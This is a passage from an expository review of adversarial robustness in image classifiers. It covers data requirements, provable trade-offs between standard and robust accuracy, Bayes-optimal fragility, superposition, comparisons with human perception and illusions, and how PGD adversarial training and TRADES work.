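and choose the class with the lowest score. An unaltered input scores 0 for its own class and at least 2 for every other class. Moving the input by at most $r$ changes its distance to any set by at most $r$, so it changes each score by at most 1. After the attack, the right class scores at most 1 and every other class scores at least 1. The right class therefore still has the lowest score, apart from possible ties at exactly the full budget.

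This theorem does not apply to the artificial task because the task's Gaussian noise can take any value, which leaves no gap between the classes. Yang and colleagues conclude that the conflict between the two accuracies is not intrinsic to image classification.

Their measurements do not fully support that conclusion. The classifier in the proof needs the distance to an entire class, such as every photograph of a frog that anyone could take, but they measured only finite collections. Two photographs of different scenes nearly always differ a lot in at least one pixel, whatever they show. Shuffling the labels of a collection with no near-duplicates would therefore leave its classes far apart, and a robust classifier for that collection would still exist, although there would be nothing to learn. Measured separation shows that a robust rule can fit the measured pictures, but it may fail on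 new ones. Yang and colleagues accept that unlimited data might contain close pairs from different classes, but they expect such pairs to be too rare to matter on the test sets.

A classifier that is accurate on both ordinary and attacked pictures can also exist and still be hard to find. After adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a network classified about 93% of attacked training pictures correctly but only 44% of attacked test pictures, so much of what it learned did not carry over to new pictures. On MNIST, the same method raised robust accuracy from 60% to 97% without lowering standard accuracy.

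### When robustness needs more data

A drop of 50 points between training and test pictures suggests that a good classifier may exist but that CIFAR-10 contains too few examples for training to find it. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proposed this explanation for a similar drop in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. They proved it for a simple model in which two classes form Gaussian clouds around the points $\theta$ and $-\theta$. There are $d$ features, the coordinates of $\theta$ are about 1 in size, and the noise in each feature has a standard deviation $\sigma$ proportional to $d^{1/4}$.

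In this model, one labelled example is enough to reach 99% standard accuracy. Reaching 99% robust accuracy takes a number of examples proportional to $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$, if the budget $\varepsilon$ is at most a quarter and not extremely small. If the number of examples is smaller than this by a factor of about $\log d$, no learning algorithm achieves robust accuracy much better than guessing.

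Robustness needs more examples because an attacker can make small errors add up. A learner that averages $n$ examples gets each coordinate of $\theta$ wrong by about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. When it scores an ordinary input, these errors are as likely to help as to hurt, so most of them cancel. An attacker moves every feature in the direction that lowers the score for the right class, and so exploits every error. The attack lowers the score, which would otherwise be about $d$, by about $\varepsilon d\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. The classifier stays accurate under attack only if $n$ is larger than about $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$, which is proportional to $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$.

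Whether robustness requires extra examples depends on the task. In a second model, Schmidt and colleagues made every feature either +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again needed many examples to be robust. But rounding each feature to the nearer of +1 and −1 undoes any small alteration, and then one example is enough. MNIST pixels are mostly pure black or pure white, which may be why robustness was easy to achieve there.

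A shortage of data can also make adversarial training reduce standard accuracy, even when a perfect robust model exists. Raghunathan and colleagues show this with a linear model. Suppose such a model has two weights whose true values are 1 and 0, and it chooses the smallest weights that fit its data. With no data, it sets both to 0. If it is then given one correctly labelled example in which both features equal 1, the weights must add up to 1, so it sets both to 0.5. This moves the first weight closer to its true value and the second further away. If the features have variances of 1 and 5 on common inputs, the average squared error rises from 1 to 1.5. A second correctly labelled example whose features are in a different ratio would have determined both weights.

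In CIFAR-10 experiments by Raghunathan and colleagues, adversarial training reduced standard accuracy less as the training set grew. Tsipras and colleagues had reported almost the opposite, that adversarial training helped standard accuracy when examples were scarce, especially on MNIST, and hurt it when they were plentiful. Both findings could be parts of the same curve. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a model by Min and colleagues in which, for a weak attacker, the loss in standard accuracy first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks to zero.

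Robust accuracy can require far more data than standard accuracy. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, constructed a task in which each input is a random string of +1s and −1s, and every possible string has an arbitrary label. Each input also has a feature that encodes the label, but so faintly that a tiny alteration erases it. A classifier that uses this feature achieves perfect standard accuracy. A robust classifier has to learn the strings' labels instead, and because the labels follow no pattern, it can only memorise those in its training data. There are 67 million possible strings of 26 entries, so a million examples cover less than 2% of them, and average robust accuracy stays below 51% whatever the learning method. Each added entry doubles the number of possible strings.

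CIFAR-10 partly shares this property. Prach and Lampert ranked the directions in which its images vary by how much variance each one holds. Removing the top 512 left only about 2% of the variance, yet a standard network trained on what remained reached about 85% test accuracy. A network trained on only the top 16 directions, which hold about 72% of the variance, reached 43%. Much of the information that helps standard accuracy is therefore in small variations that an attacker can erase.

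They also found that each doubling of the training set added about five points of certified robust accuracy, the share of test pictures for which the network's design guarantees a right answer under every alteration within the budget. Extra computation helped much less.

Two papers from 2026 seem to contradict all this. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) and *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) prove that, in the worst case, robust learning needs no more data than ordinary learning, apart from a constant factor. Their theorems concern a chosen family of classifiers, such as all linear ones. The family's VC dimension, a measure of its flexibility, is the size of the largest set of inputs it can label in every possible way. If some member of the family is perfectly robust, the number of examples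 needed is proportional to the VC dimension divided by the error rate the designer will accept. The best earlier upper bound on that number could grow exponentially with the VC dimension. Hanneke and Shaeiri also cover families with no perfectly robust member, where the learner approaches the robust accuracy of the family's best member.

These theorems are compatible with the earlier examples because they compare worst cases within a single family. Linear classifiers on $d$ features have a VC dimension of about $d$, so the guarantee allows for far more than the $\sqrt{d}$ examples that the two Gaussian clouds require. Those clouds were an unusually easy task for ordinary learning. In Prach and Lampert's task, the robust classifier belongs to the family of all rulebooks, which has a VC dimension of 67 million, while an ordinary learner can use a family containing only the rule "read the faint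 feature". A designer may still need far more data for robustness because the robust classifier may belong to a much more flexible family.

The guarantee also requires a different way of training. Montasser recounts a 2019 result about a family of classifiers with a VC dimension of 1, in which no method that outputs a single member of the family, as adversarial training does, can learn robustly. The new methods instead train many classifiers on random portions of the data and take a majority vote. An attacker may be able to fool any one of these classifiers, but to change the vote they have to find an alteration that fools at least half of them at once.

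This can take a lot of computation. Montasser proved that some families with a VC dimension of 10 require 2,047 training runs, no matter how much data is available. Many natural families need far fewer. The theorems also assume that each run finds the best robust fit to its data, which adversarial training only approximates.

### What can remain with unlimited data

Some tasks, but not all, would force a choice between the two accuracies even with unlimited data. In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022) studied two Gaussian classes with the same spread in every direction. When the classes are equally common, the boundary halfway between them is best for both ordinary and attacked inputs. When one class is more common, the best boundaries differ, so no classifier can be the best on both measures, whatever the training method or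 amount of data.

Suppose a single feature has class means of +1 and −1, both standard deviations are 1, and 90% of inputs belong to the +1 class. The best boundary for ordinary inputs is at −1.10. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 in effect moves each class mean 0.5 closer to the other. The feature is then weaker evidence of the class, so the class proportions matter more, just as the prior mattered more at low contrast in the speed estimate. The best robust boundary is therefore at −2.20.

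| | Boundary at −1.10 | Boundary at −2.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy | 93.0% | 91.1% |
| Robust accuracy | 87.8% | 90.1% |
| Unaltered inputs of the rare class classified correctly | 46% | 12% |

The robust classifier loses less than two points of overall accuracy, but it misses most of the rare class even without an attack. The effect can be more extreme with three classes. In an example from Dobriban and colleagues, the classifier with the better robust accuracy never predicts the middle class, although that class makes up 30% of the inputs.

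A task with equally common classes can also force a choice if their features vary by different amounts. Kumano (2026) proved this in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* for in-context learning, in which a trained model picks up a new task from labelled examples in its input without changing its weights. The theorem covers a simplified transformer, the type of network behind most language models, trained on a family of tasks with two Gaussian classes. The tasks share means and variances but point in different directions.

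For a feature with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\lambda_i$, the best classifier for ordinary inputs gives it a weight proportional to $\mu_i/\lambda_i$. The best robust classifier uses

$$w_i=\frac{\mu_i}{\lambda_i+\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is zero without an attacker and grows with the budget. If every feature that carries information has the same variance, $\tau$ reduces all the weights in proportion and leaves the classifier's answers unchanged. If the variances differ, $\tau$ reduces the weights of the steadiest features the most.

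In one example, the first feature has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and the second has a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.01. The ordinary weights, 1 and 20, give 98.7% standard accuracy but only 0.5% robust accuracy against an attacker who can move the input a total distance of 0.54. The best robust weights, 0.50 and 0.20, give 86.0% standard accuracy and 69.2% robust accuracy.

Kumano proved that adversarial training loses standard accuracy in this setting, even with unlimited tasks and examples, whenever the budget is above zero and the informative directions have at least two different variances. Otherwise it loses none. The theorem assumes that the network has enough layers and that the attacker can't fully cancel the difference between the class means. Ordinary six-layer transformers also lost some standard accuracy when Kumano trained them adversarially on photographs.

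The paper also shows that, to come within a fixed margin of the best possible error, the model needs one labelled example for ordinary prediction but about $\sqrt{d}$ for robust prediction. Schmidt and colleagues found the same growth, but this result assumes an attacker strong enough to cancel nearly all the difference between the classes.

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, bound how much the best robust classifier can differ from the Bayes-optimal one when the adversarial budget $\varepsilon$ is small. They measure geometric accuracy, which is how closely the regions that the two classifiers assign to a class match. Within any bounded area, the mismatch is at most proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ if the Bayes-optimal boundary has corners, and to $\varepsilon$ if it is smooth.

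The theorem requires the probability densities of the two classes to vary smoothly near the boundary, and the difference between them to grow at least in proportion to the distance from it. It also allows the classifier's boundary to take any shape. Under these conditions, moving the boundary by a small distance $t$ lowers standard accuracy by at most an amount proportional to $t^2$, because inputs near the boundary are almost equally likely to belong to either class. If the boundary is smooth, halving a small perturbation budget therefore cuts the largest possible loss of standard accuracy to about a quarter.

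This theorem does not cover Tsipras and colleagues' task, because the task's first feature takes only two values. Their limit also applies only once the budget reaches $2\eta$, so it does not rule out a good classifier at smaller budgets.

Morris and colleagues extend their result to finite data, but the number of examples it requires can grow as fast as $1/\varepsilon^{3d}$. Ignoring constants, a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ could require a million examples with two features, and each further feature would multiply that number by a thousand. Images have far too many features for the finite-data guarantee to be useful in practice.

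### Checks on a particular task

A designer can begin by looking for label overlap, meaning inputs that could reasonably have more than one label. The designer can ask several people to label the same sample, or search for duplicates with different labels, like those in SVHN. Some disagreements are mistakes that the designer can correct, but others reflect real ambiguity, which an attacker can exploit.

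The speed estimator is an extreme case, since any measured speed could have come from any true speed. But it matters how much the measurements from different true speeds overlap. At the higher contrast, a designer could drop the prior because it barely reduced the average error.

Next, for each example, the designer finds the nearest one with a different label and checks whether the two are less than twice the attack budget apart. If they are, the attacker can turn both into the same input, and any classifier must get at least one of them wrong. *Universal Lower-Bounds on Classification Error under Adversarial Attacks and Random Corruption* (Dohmatob, 2020) shows that matching up such pairs gives a minimum error for every classifier. If a sample of 10,000 examples contains 300 of these pairs and no two pairs share an example, no classifier can exceed 97% robust accuracy on that sample.

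Yang and colleagues cite similar calculations for standard image collections, which gave a minimum error of zero at the usual budgets. A result of zero is weak evidence that the task doesn't force a choice, because a larger sample may contain closer pairs. The designer should repeat the measurement on larger and larger samples to see whether the separation keeps falling.

Learning curves can then show whether the problem is too little data. The designer trains one model normally and another adversarially on an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of the examples, and records standard and adversarial accuracy at each size. If the adversarially trained model does much better on attacked training examples than on attacked test examples, and its accuracy on the latter is still rising as examples are added, more data should help. The designer also plots the difference in standard accuracy between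 the two models. If it shrinks steadily as examples are added, the loss probably comes from limited data. If it levels off, the classes may overlap, or the model may be too simple to represent a robust rule. The designer can test the second explanation by training a larger model.

The curves also give a rough estimate of how much data higher robust accuracy would require. At five points per doubling, gaining 20 points would take 16 times as much data, which for CIFAR-10 means going from 50,000 training pictures to 800,000. The amount needed would probably be higher, because Prach and Lampert found on MNIST that the gains shrink as accuracy approaches 100%.

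## Telling errors of optimal guessing from errors of poor learning

When a constructed input fools a system, the designer needs to know whether the Bayes-optimal system would get it wrong too. The speed estimator is optimal for its Gaussian world but still badly underestimates the speed of a faint object moving at speed 4. Correcting that error would raise its average error. But if the optimal system would get the input right, the error comes from poor learning, and a designer can in principle correct it without losing any standard accuracy.

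Nobody can apply this test directly to photographs, because nobody knows their true distribution. Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, applied it to pictures they had generated themselves. (Yair Weiss also co-wrote the 2002 paper on motion illusions.)

### Pictures with a known best answer

Richardson and Weiss took real pictures in two classes, such as smiling and unsmiling faces, and modelled each class as a set of Gaussian clouds. Each cloud varies widely in a few directions, ten for the faces, and only by slight random noise in the others. They then drew new pictures from these clouds and used only those for training and testing. The new faces are a little blurred but realistic. Because the clouds give the exact probability of any picture under each class, the optimal classifier picks the class that makes the picture more probable. It scored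 close to 100% on all 15 datasets, 12 of faces and three of pairs of handwritten digits.

Whether the optimal classifier is robust depends on the noise. Let cloud $i$ have its centre at $\mu_i$ and vary widely along the directions in the matrix $A_i$, so that its pictures lie close to a flat surface. Let $d$ be the smallest distance between a surface from one class and a surface from the other:

$$d=\min_{i,j,z_1,z_2}\big\|\mu_i+A_iz_1-(\mu_j+A_jz_2)\big\|.$$

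Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in pixel values. Suppose all the clouds have the same small amount of noise and the same spread along their surfaces. As the noise shrinks to zero, the optimal rule becomes "choose the class with the nearest surface". Yang and colleagues used a similar rule for separated classes, and the same reasoning shows that, for nearly all ordinary pictures, no alteration smaller than $d/2$ can change the answer. This argument does not depend on the number of pixels, so having many pixels does not by itself make a classifier fragile.

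The optimal classifier can be fragile when the two classes have different amounts of noise. Suppose a factory cuts rods whose lengths have a standard deviation of 0.01 mm, and a workshop cuts equally many by hand, with the same average length but a standard deviation of 1 mm. The best rule classifies a rod as factory-made if its length is within 0.03 mm of the average, and it is right 98.7% of the time. But changing the length of almost any factory rod by about 0.03 mm reverses the classification. Widening this margin to 0.06 mm would protect the factory rods from such changes but reduce accuracy to 97.6%.

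Richardson and Weiss proved that, in general, if one class hardly varies in some direction and the other does, nearly every input from the first class lies close to the optimal boundary. They also made asymmetric versions of their collections by giving each class one extra cloud with 50 times as much noise. The average alteration needed to change the optimal classifier's answer fell from 3.3 to 0.9 for male and female faces, and from 3.1 to 0.8 for smiling and unsmiling ones. Alterations below about 1.5 are almost invisible on these faces, while those of about 3 visibly change them.

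### What the networks learned instead

The symmetric collections make a clean test, because any fragility in a classifier trained on them must come from the way it learned. Richardson and Weiss trained a convolutional network, a common type of image classifier that applies small filters across the whole picture, on each of the 15. They also trained two support vector machines, which look for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes. The linear version can only draw a flat boundary. The RBF version measures how close an input is to stored training examples, which allows a curved one. The average alteration needed to fool each classifier was:

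| Task | Optimal classifier | Convolutional network | Linear support vector machine | RBF support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 3.14 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Eyeglasses | 3.89 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.39 |
| Heavy makeup | 3.07 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 2.36 |
| Digits 0 and 6 | 2.98 | 1.84 | 1.09 | 2.69 |
| Digits 4 and 5 | 3.16 | 2.22 | 1.02 | 2.83 |

The network was more fragile than the optimal classifier on all 15 collections, though the difference was smaller for digits. Both scored 100% on unaltered pictures in the "Smiling" collection, so the network gained no accuracy there from its fragility.

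A shortage of data doesn't explain the result. Schmidt and colleagues had shown that robustness can require many more examples, but increasing the training set to a million pictures did not make these networks significantly more robust. Adding filters, adding layers or training for longer didn't help significantly either.

The RBF machine shows that a learner can find a much more robust rule from the same pictures. But it gave up some accuracy, scoring only 96% on unaltered "Smiling" pictures and averaging 95% across the face collections. The optimal classifier was both more accurate and more robust, which is evidence that this loss was unnecessary.

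Richardson and Weiss also tried adversarial training. Only one of their settings produced a robust network, and that network was much less accurate than the optimal classifier. So if standard accuracy falls after adversarial training, a designer can't conclude that the task made the drop unavoidable.

### How far the synthetic result carries over

On five tasks with real photographs of faces, the convolutional network and the linear machine were again easy to fool and the RBF machine was not. The RBF machine's standard accuracy was 0.3 to 5 points lower than the network's. The pattern was the same for ten pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, where the RBF machine was on average 7 points less accurate. No optimal classifier is known for these pictures, so nobody can tell whether robustness required this loss of accuracy or the RBF machine was a weaker learner. Richardson and Weiss did only a minimal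 search for good settings.

On real test photographs, networks trained on the synthetic faces scored only about five points lower than networks trained on real ones, which suggests that the two kinds of picture have much in common. But that comparison reveals little about the faint noise that determines whether the optimal classifier is robust. Richardson and Weiss set that noise to the same small value everywhere in the symmetric collections. Their experiment proves that ordinary training can produce avoidable errors, but it can't show what share of a network's errors on real photographs is avoidable.

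A designer could repeat the exercise for a particular task by fitting a model to each class, drawing synthetic inputs from these models and training the usual network on them. If small alterations cause errors in the network but not in the optimal classifier for the synthetic inputs, the training method is at least part of the cause. The designer should keep the noise levels estimated from the real data, because making them equal would remove the asymmetries that could make the optimal classifier fragile.

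### Useful patterns and crowded networks

In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples exploit non-robust features, like the weak ones in Tsipras and colleagues' artificial task. In one experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered pictures so that a network mislabelled them, for example labelling a dog "cat", then trained a new network on the altered pictures with those wrong labels. The new network still learned to classify unaltered pictures.

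The alterations must therefore contain patterns that occur in real pictures of cats. If a classifier can't match the best standard accuracy without such patterns, removing its errors on altered pictures will lower its accuracy on ordinary ones. But the experiment shows only that the patterns are useful, and a classifier might do as well with more robust ones.

Evidence is mixed on whether networks become fragile when their training data has no non-robust features. According to Richardson and Weiss, Ilyas and colleagues built a synthetic dataset without such features, and a network trained on it was robust. But Richardson and Weiss's own networks became fragile when trained on symmetric data, and they cite a 2019 experiment by Nakkiran in which networks became fragile when trained on noisy data that had no non-robust features. Non-robust features and poor learning both seem to cause fragility,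 and a single network could suffer from both.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute adversarial examples to the way networks store features. A layer with $n$ units can hold only $n$ directions at right angles to one another. In superposition, the network stores many more than $n$ features by letting their directions overlap slightly, which can work if most features are absent from most inputs. Activating feature $i$ with strength $a_i$ then also produces a false signal for feature $j$, proportional to $a_i$ times the overlap between their directions.

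On common inputs few features are active, so the false signals stay small and the network can learn to ignore them. An attacker can make many small false signals add up by changing many features at once. Suppose a layer stores 100 features, and one of them, the target, overlaps each of the other 99 by 0.2 in one direction or the other. Three of those features active at strength 1 produce a false signal of at most 0.6. But an attacker who changes all 99 by 0.05, choosing the sign of each change so that the false signals add up, produces a total of 0.99, almost as strong as the target feature at strength 1.

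Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. When they made features rarer, the networks stored more features per unit and generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced the number of features stored per unit.

The evidence from a full-sized image classifier is less direct, because nobody can yet measure or control its superposition. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks meant to separate a layer's activity into individual features. These reconstructed the activity of adversarially trained versions of ResNet18 more accurately, which suggests that their features overlap less. A strong attack also made 2.8 times as many features active in the last stage of the network. Both results fit the theory, but Gorton and Lewis accept that they may have other causes and that they can't say how much superposition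 contributes.

Superposition complicates the diagnosis because "optimal" could mean the best system of any size or the best of a fixed size. A large enough system could store its features without overlap, so errors due to superposition may be avoidable in principle. But a network of fixed size has to drop some features to reduce the overlap, and dropping useful ones lowers standard accuracy. Gorton and Lewis call this trade-off fundamental if superposition is the main cause. This trade-off resembles the tilt illusion, which Benjamin and colleagues attributed to the efficient use of limited resources. A designer who suspects superposition can test whether a larger network loses less standard accuracy when trained to be robust.

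### One weakness behind an illusion and an attack

*Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues, 2026) gives the closest link so far between an illusion and an adversarial example. It studies FlyNet, a network that copies the wiring of a fruit fly's visual system. FlyNet has 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections, but training adjusts only 734 parameters. Its developers trained it to detect motion in film. Garcia-Duran and colleagues added a small classifier that uses FlyNet's motion neurons to predict whether an approaching sphere or cube will hit the viewer.

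FlyNet performed well under flicker, noise and fog. It failed when the researchers used its internal workings to design a surface pattern for the object that made FlyNet predict a miss when the object was on course to hit.

It also failed on reverse-phi, an illusion in which a moving pattern swaps light and dark between frames and seems to move backwards. People, macaques and flies all respond to it, and flies turn the wrong way. When Garcia-Duran and colleagues swapped light and dark on the approaching object, the predicted probability of a hit dropped sharply at each swap and recovered between swaps.

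They traced both failures to the same measurement. Take two neighbouring points in the fly's view, with $i$ closer to the centre than $j$, and let $C$ be the brightness at a point minus the average over the whole view. The statistic is

$$g=\big\langle C_i(t-\tau)\,C_j(t)-C_j(t-\tau)\,C_i(t)\big\rangle,$$

where $\tau$ is a delay of 80 milliseconds and the angle brackets denote an average over time and over all such pairs. The image of an approaching object spreads outwards, so whatever was at the inner point tends to reach the outer point a moment later. The first product is then usually positive, and so is $g$. If light and dark swap during the delay, the product becomes negative and the motion registers as inward. The adversarial patterns also reversed $g$, to values close to those that reverse-phi produced.

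To check that this was enough to cause the failure, the researchers designed patterns that minimised $g$, without using FlyNet. The predicted probability of a hit fell to about 0.3 for these patterns but stayed above 0.8 for patterns that maximised $g$.

The strangeness of the adversarial patterns can't by itself explain why FlyNet failed. Garcia-Duran and colleagues started from a pattern that fooled the system and searched for the nearest pattern that restored the right answer. This new pattern was just as far from the training patterns as the adversarial one, yet the classifier recovered, and so did estimates of the object's position and speed that the researchers read from the same neurons.

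A shared mechanism doesn't mean that both errors are unavoidable. Moving objects rarely swap light and dark in nature, so a system that had learned from ordinary motion would probably misread reverse-phi even if it were optimal. But an approaching object with an unusual surface pattern still expands like any other, and a better system might detect that expansion. Networks with the same kind of dynamics but without the fly's exact wiring were more robust than FlyNet to every adversarial attack in the study. One of them had the same number of connections, though far more trainable parameters. This suggests the adversarial errors are at least partly avoidable.

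The result comes from one yes-or-no task and one network, FlyNet, which the researchers assembled from two trained versions. FlyNet also lacks the neurons that trigger a real fly's escape. Nobody has yet shown the adversarial patterns to flies, but doing so could test the study's prediction.

### Do images made to fool machines also fool people?

If people made the same errors as networks, we would have reason to suspect that the errors come from the scenes and not from the way networks learn. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered photographs to fool ten networks at once, changing each pixel value by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255. They showed each picture to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds, followed by random patterns to interrupt further processing. The viewers chose between two labels, such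 as "cat" and "dog".

People made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on pictures with the same alteration turned upside down. The upside-down alteration hardly affected networks. The effect on people was modest. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report what appears to be the same experiment and estimate that the error rate rose by 4 to 9 percentage points. In another condition, viewers had to choose between two wrong labels. They might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to answer "cat" or "dog". They chose the attacker's label more often than chance. With unlimited time, however, people generally named the pictures correctly.

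Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and made the alterations much smaller. In one of their experiments, 389 people compared two altered copies of a photograph. For example, one copy was altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and people chose the more cat-like one. With changes of at most 2 levels, they picked the copy that the attack predicted 52% of the time. A network not used to design the alterations picked it 85.3% of the time. Across changes of 2 to 16 levels, people's choices averaged 5 to 7 percentage points above chance. Elsayed and Mozer (2024) report in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that participants typically felt their choices were arbitrary.

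People pick up some of the patterns that fool networks, but give them far less weight than the networks do. This supports the idea that the patterns carry real information about common scenes, and suggests that a good visual system doesn't have to let them outweigh everything else in the picture.

Larger alterations can change what people see if they are made using an adversarially trained network. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used such networks to shift photographs towards one of eight other animal categories. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, chose among nine labels, and picked the intended one 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Alterations of the same size from an ordinary network had no such effect.

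These alterations were ten times as large as those used to train the networks. If spread evenly, they would change each pixel value by about 8% of the brightness range, and some may have changed what the picture really shows. The results are therefore weak evidence that people make the errors that tiny alterations cause in ordinary networks, but they do show that adversarial training makes networks respond to patterns that also matter to people.

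But a robust network can still categorise pictures very differently from people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 pictures on which two robust networks confidently disagreed. Sixty people then chose between the two networks' labels, with ten people per picture. The study's four networks matched an individual's choice between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, whereas the majority choice of the other viewers matched it at least 85% of the time.

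Those network scores are not as bad as they seem, because the two networks gave opposite answers to every picture. Anyone who disagreed with one network therefore agreed with the other, and the four scores had to average 50%. A network that categorised as people do could still have scored above 85% if the others had scored lower, but none did. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The more robust of these networks agreed with people no more often than the less robust ones.

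Adversarial training controls a network's answers only near ordinary photographs, and these pictures could lie much further away. Passing a robustness test therefore doesn't show that a network's remaining errors are ones a person would make. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, recommend comparing people and networks picture by picture, since two systems with the same overall accuracy can fail on different pictures. They judge networks promising but not yet adequate as models of how people recognise objects.

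### Few illusions, many adversarial examples

Many researchers think that comparing adversarial examples with illusions makes them look more excusable than they are. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) argues that creating an illusion takes skill and effort, whereas a single calculated step can produce adversarial examples from many pictures. An attacker can also often choose which wrong label a network gives.

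*Convolutional Neural Networks Deceived by Visual Illusions* (2018) found that small networks trained to remove noise or blur or to correct colours reproduced illusions that people see. A follow-up, *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), confirmed this for brightness and colour but found that the networks' illusions may differ considerably in nature from people's. So a network can make both kinds of error, and evidence about its illusions doesn't show what causes its adversarial errors.

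People can sometimes make sense of pictures designed to fool machines. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people apparently meaningless pictures that a network had confidently labelled, and about 90% of participants matched the network's labels more often than chance. But Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, point out that someone choosing among 48 labels could score above chance with only two matches. Average agreement was about 10%, compared with 2% by chance.

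Dujmović and colleagues then gave people more plausible wrong options. For a glowing orange curve that the network had labelled "volcano", the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Across ten such pictures, people agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, down from 49.8% with random alternatives; chance was 25%. People seem to have guessed sensibly from colour and shape, whereas the network was more than 99% confident in one label out of a thousand.

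The claim that illusions are rare is less secure, because researchers have searched for the two kinds of error differently. They can calculate how each pixel affects a network's answer, but not a brain's. When Gaziv and colleagues used robust networks as a substitute for the brain, they could steer people from almost any starting picture towards a chosen label. They succeeded 55% of the time with photographs collected from the internet and social media. Human errors may therefore be more common and easier to direct than the familiar illusions suggest, although fooling people takes much larger changes to the image than fooling ordinary networks.

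An error may be unavoidable even when an attacker can choose which wrong label the system gives. Suppose Tsipras and colleagues' task had ten classes, each with its own 10,000 weak features, and that belonging to a class raised the mean of each of its features by 0.03. An attacker could lower every feature of the right class by 0.03 and raise every feature of any other class by the same amount. If there were no more robust feature to use, the altered input would look exactly like an ordinary input from the attacker's chosen class, and even the Bayes-optimal classifier would mislabel it.

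## Training and system design that improve both accuracies

Before giving up any standard accuracy, a designer should remove the errors that the Bayes-optimal system would not make. Better training can remove some of these errors. Where even the optimal classifier would misclassify a picture, the system may still avoid the error by collecting more evidence or declining to answer.

### Adversarial training, step by step

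Standard training shows a network a batch of labelled pictures and measures its loss, which is high when the network gives the right labels low probabilities. It then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss. Adversarial training first alters each picture to make the loss as high as possible. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the aim as

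$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $L$ for the loss. The maximum is an inner search for the worst alteration, and the minimum is an outer update of the weights.

The inner search usually uses projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point within the budget and repeatedly applies, in small steps, the shift that Goodfellow and colleagues applied once to the panda. After each step, it moves any pixel value that has gone past the budget back to the limit. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 10 steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255, which are typical settings for CIFAR-10. Ten steps of this size can move a pixel value across its whole permitted range, so the search can recover from a bad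 start.

The outer update then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered pictures, which keep their correct labels. This works only if the search finds alterations close to the worst ones. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The restarts found different alterations with very similar losses, which suggests that searches of this type rarely miss a much worse alteration.

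Each search step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, and so does the weight update. Ten search steps therefore multiply the computation needed for training by about eleven, and *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* reports a usual slowdown of more than tenfold. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million larger photographs, Luo and colleagues used only two search steps, which still roughly triples the computation.

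One-step searches need less computation but are risky, because a network can learn to resist one-step attacks while remaining defenceless against longer ones. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that collapsed in about half of its runs. With an added safeguard, none of four runs collapsed, and the networks averaged 50.5% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The only method in the comparison that did better used a multi-step search, which took several times as much computation.

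Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% standard accuracy with standard training. With adversarial training, it reached 87.3% standard accuracy and 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step attack. Some standard accuracy may be lost because the network is too small. When the researchers trained small networks against PGD attacks, some learned to give every picture the same label, although standard training could make the same networks accurate.

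### Choosing a balance with TRADES

The formula above uses only altered pictures and has no setting for how much each accuracy matters. A method called TRADES, from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, adds one. It starts from the fact that robust error has two parts: pictures the model gets wrong without an attack, and pictures it gets right until someone alters them. TRADES gives each part its own term:

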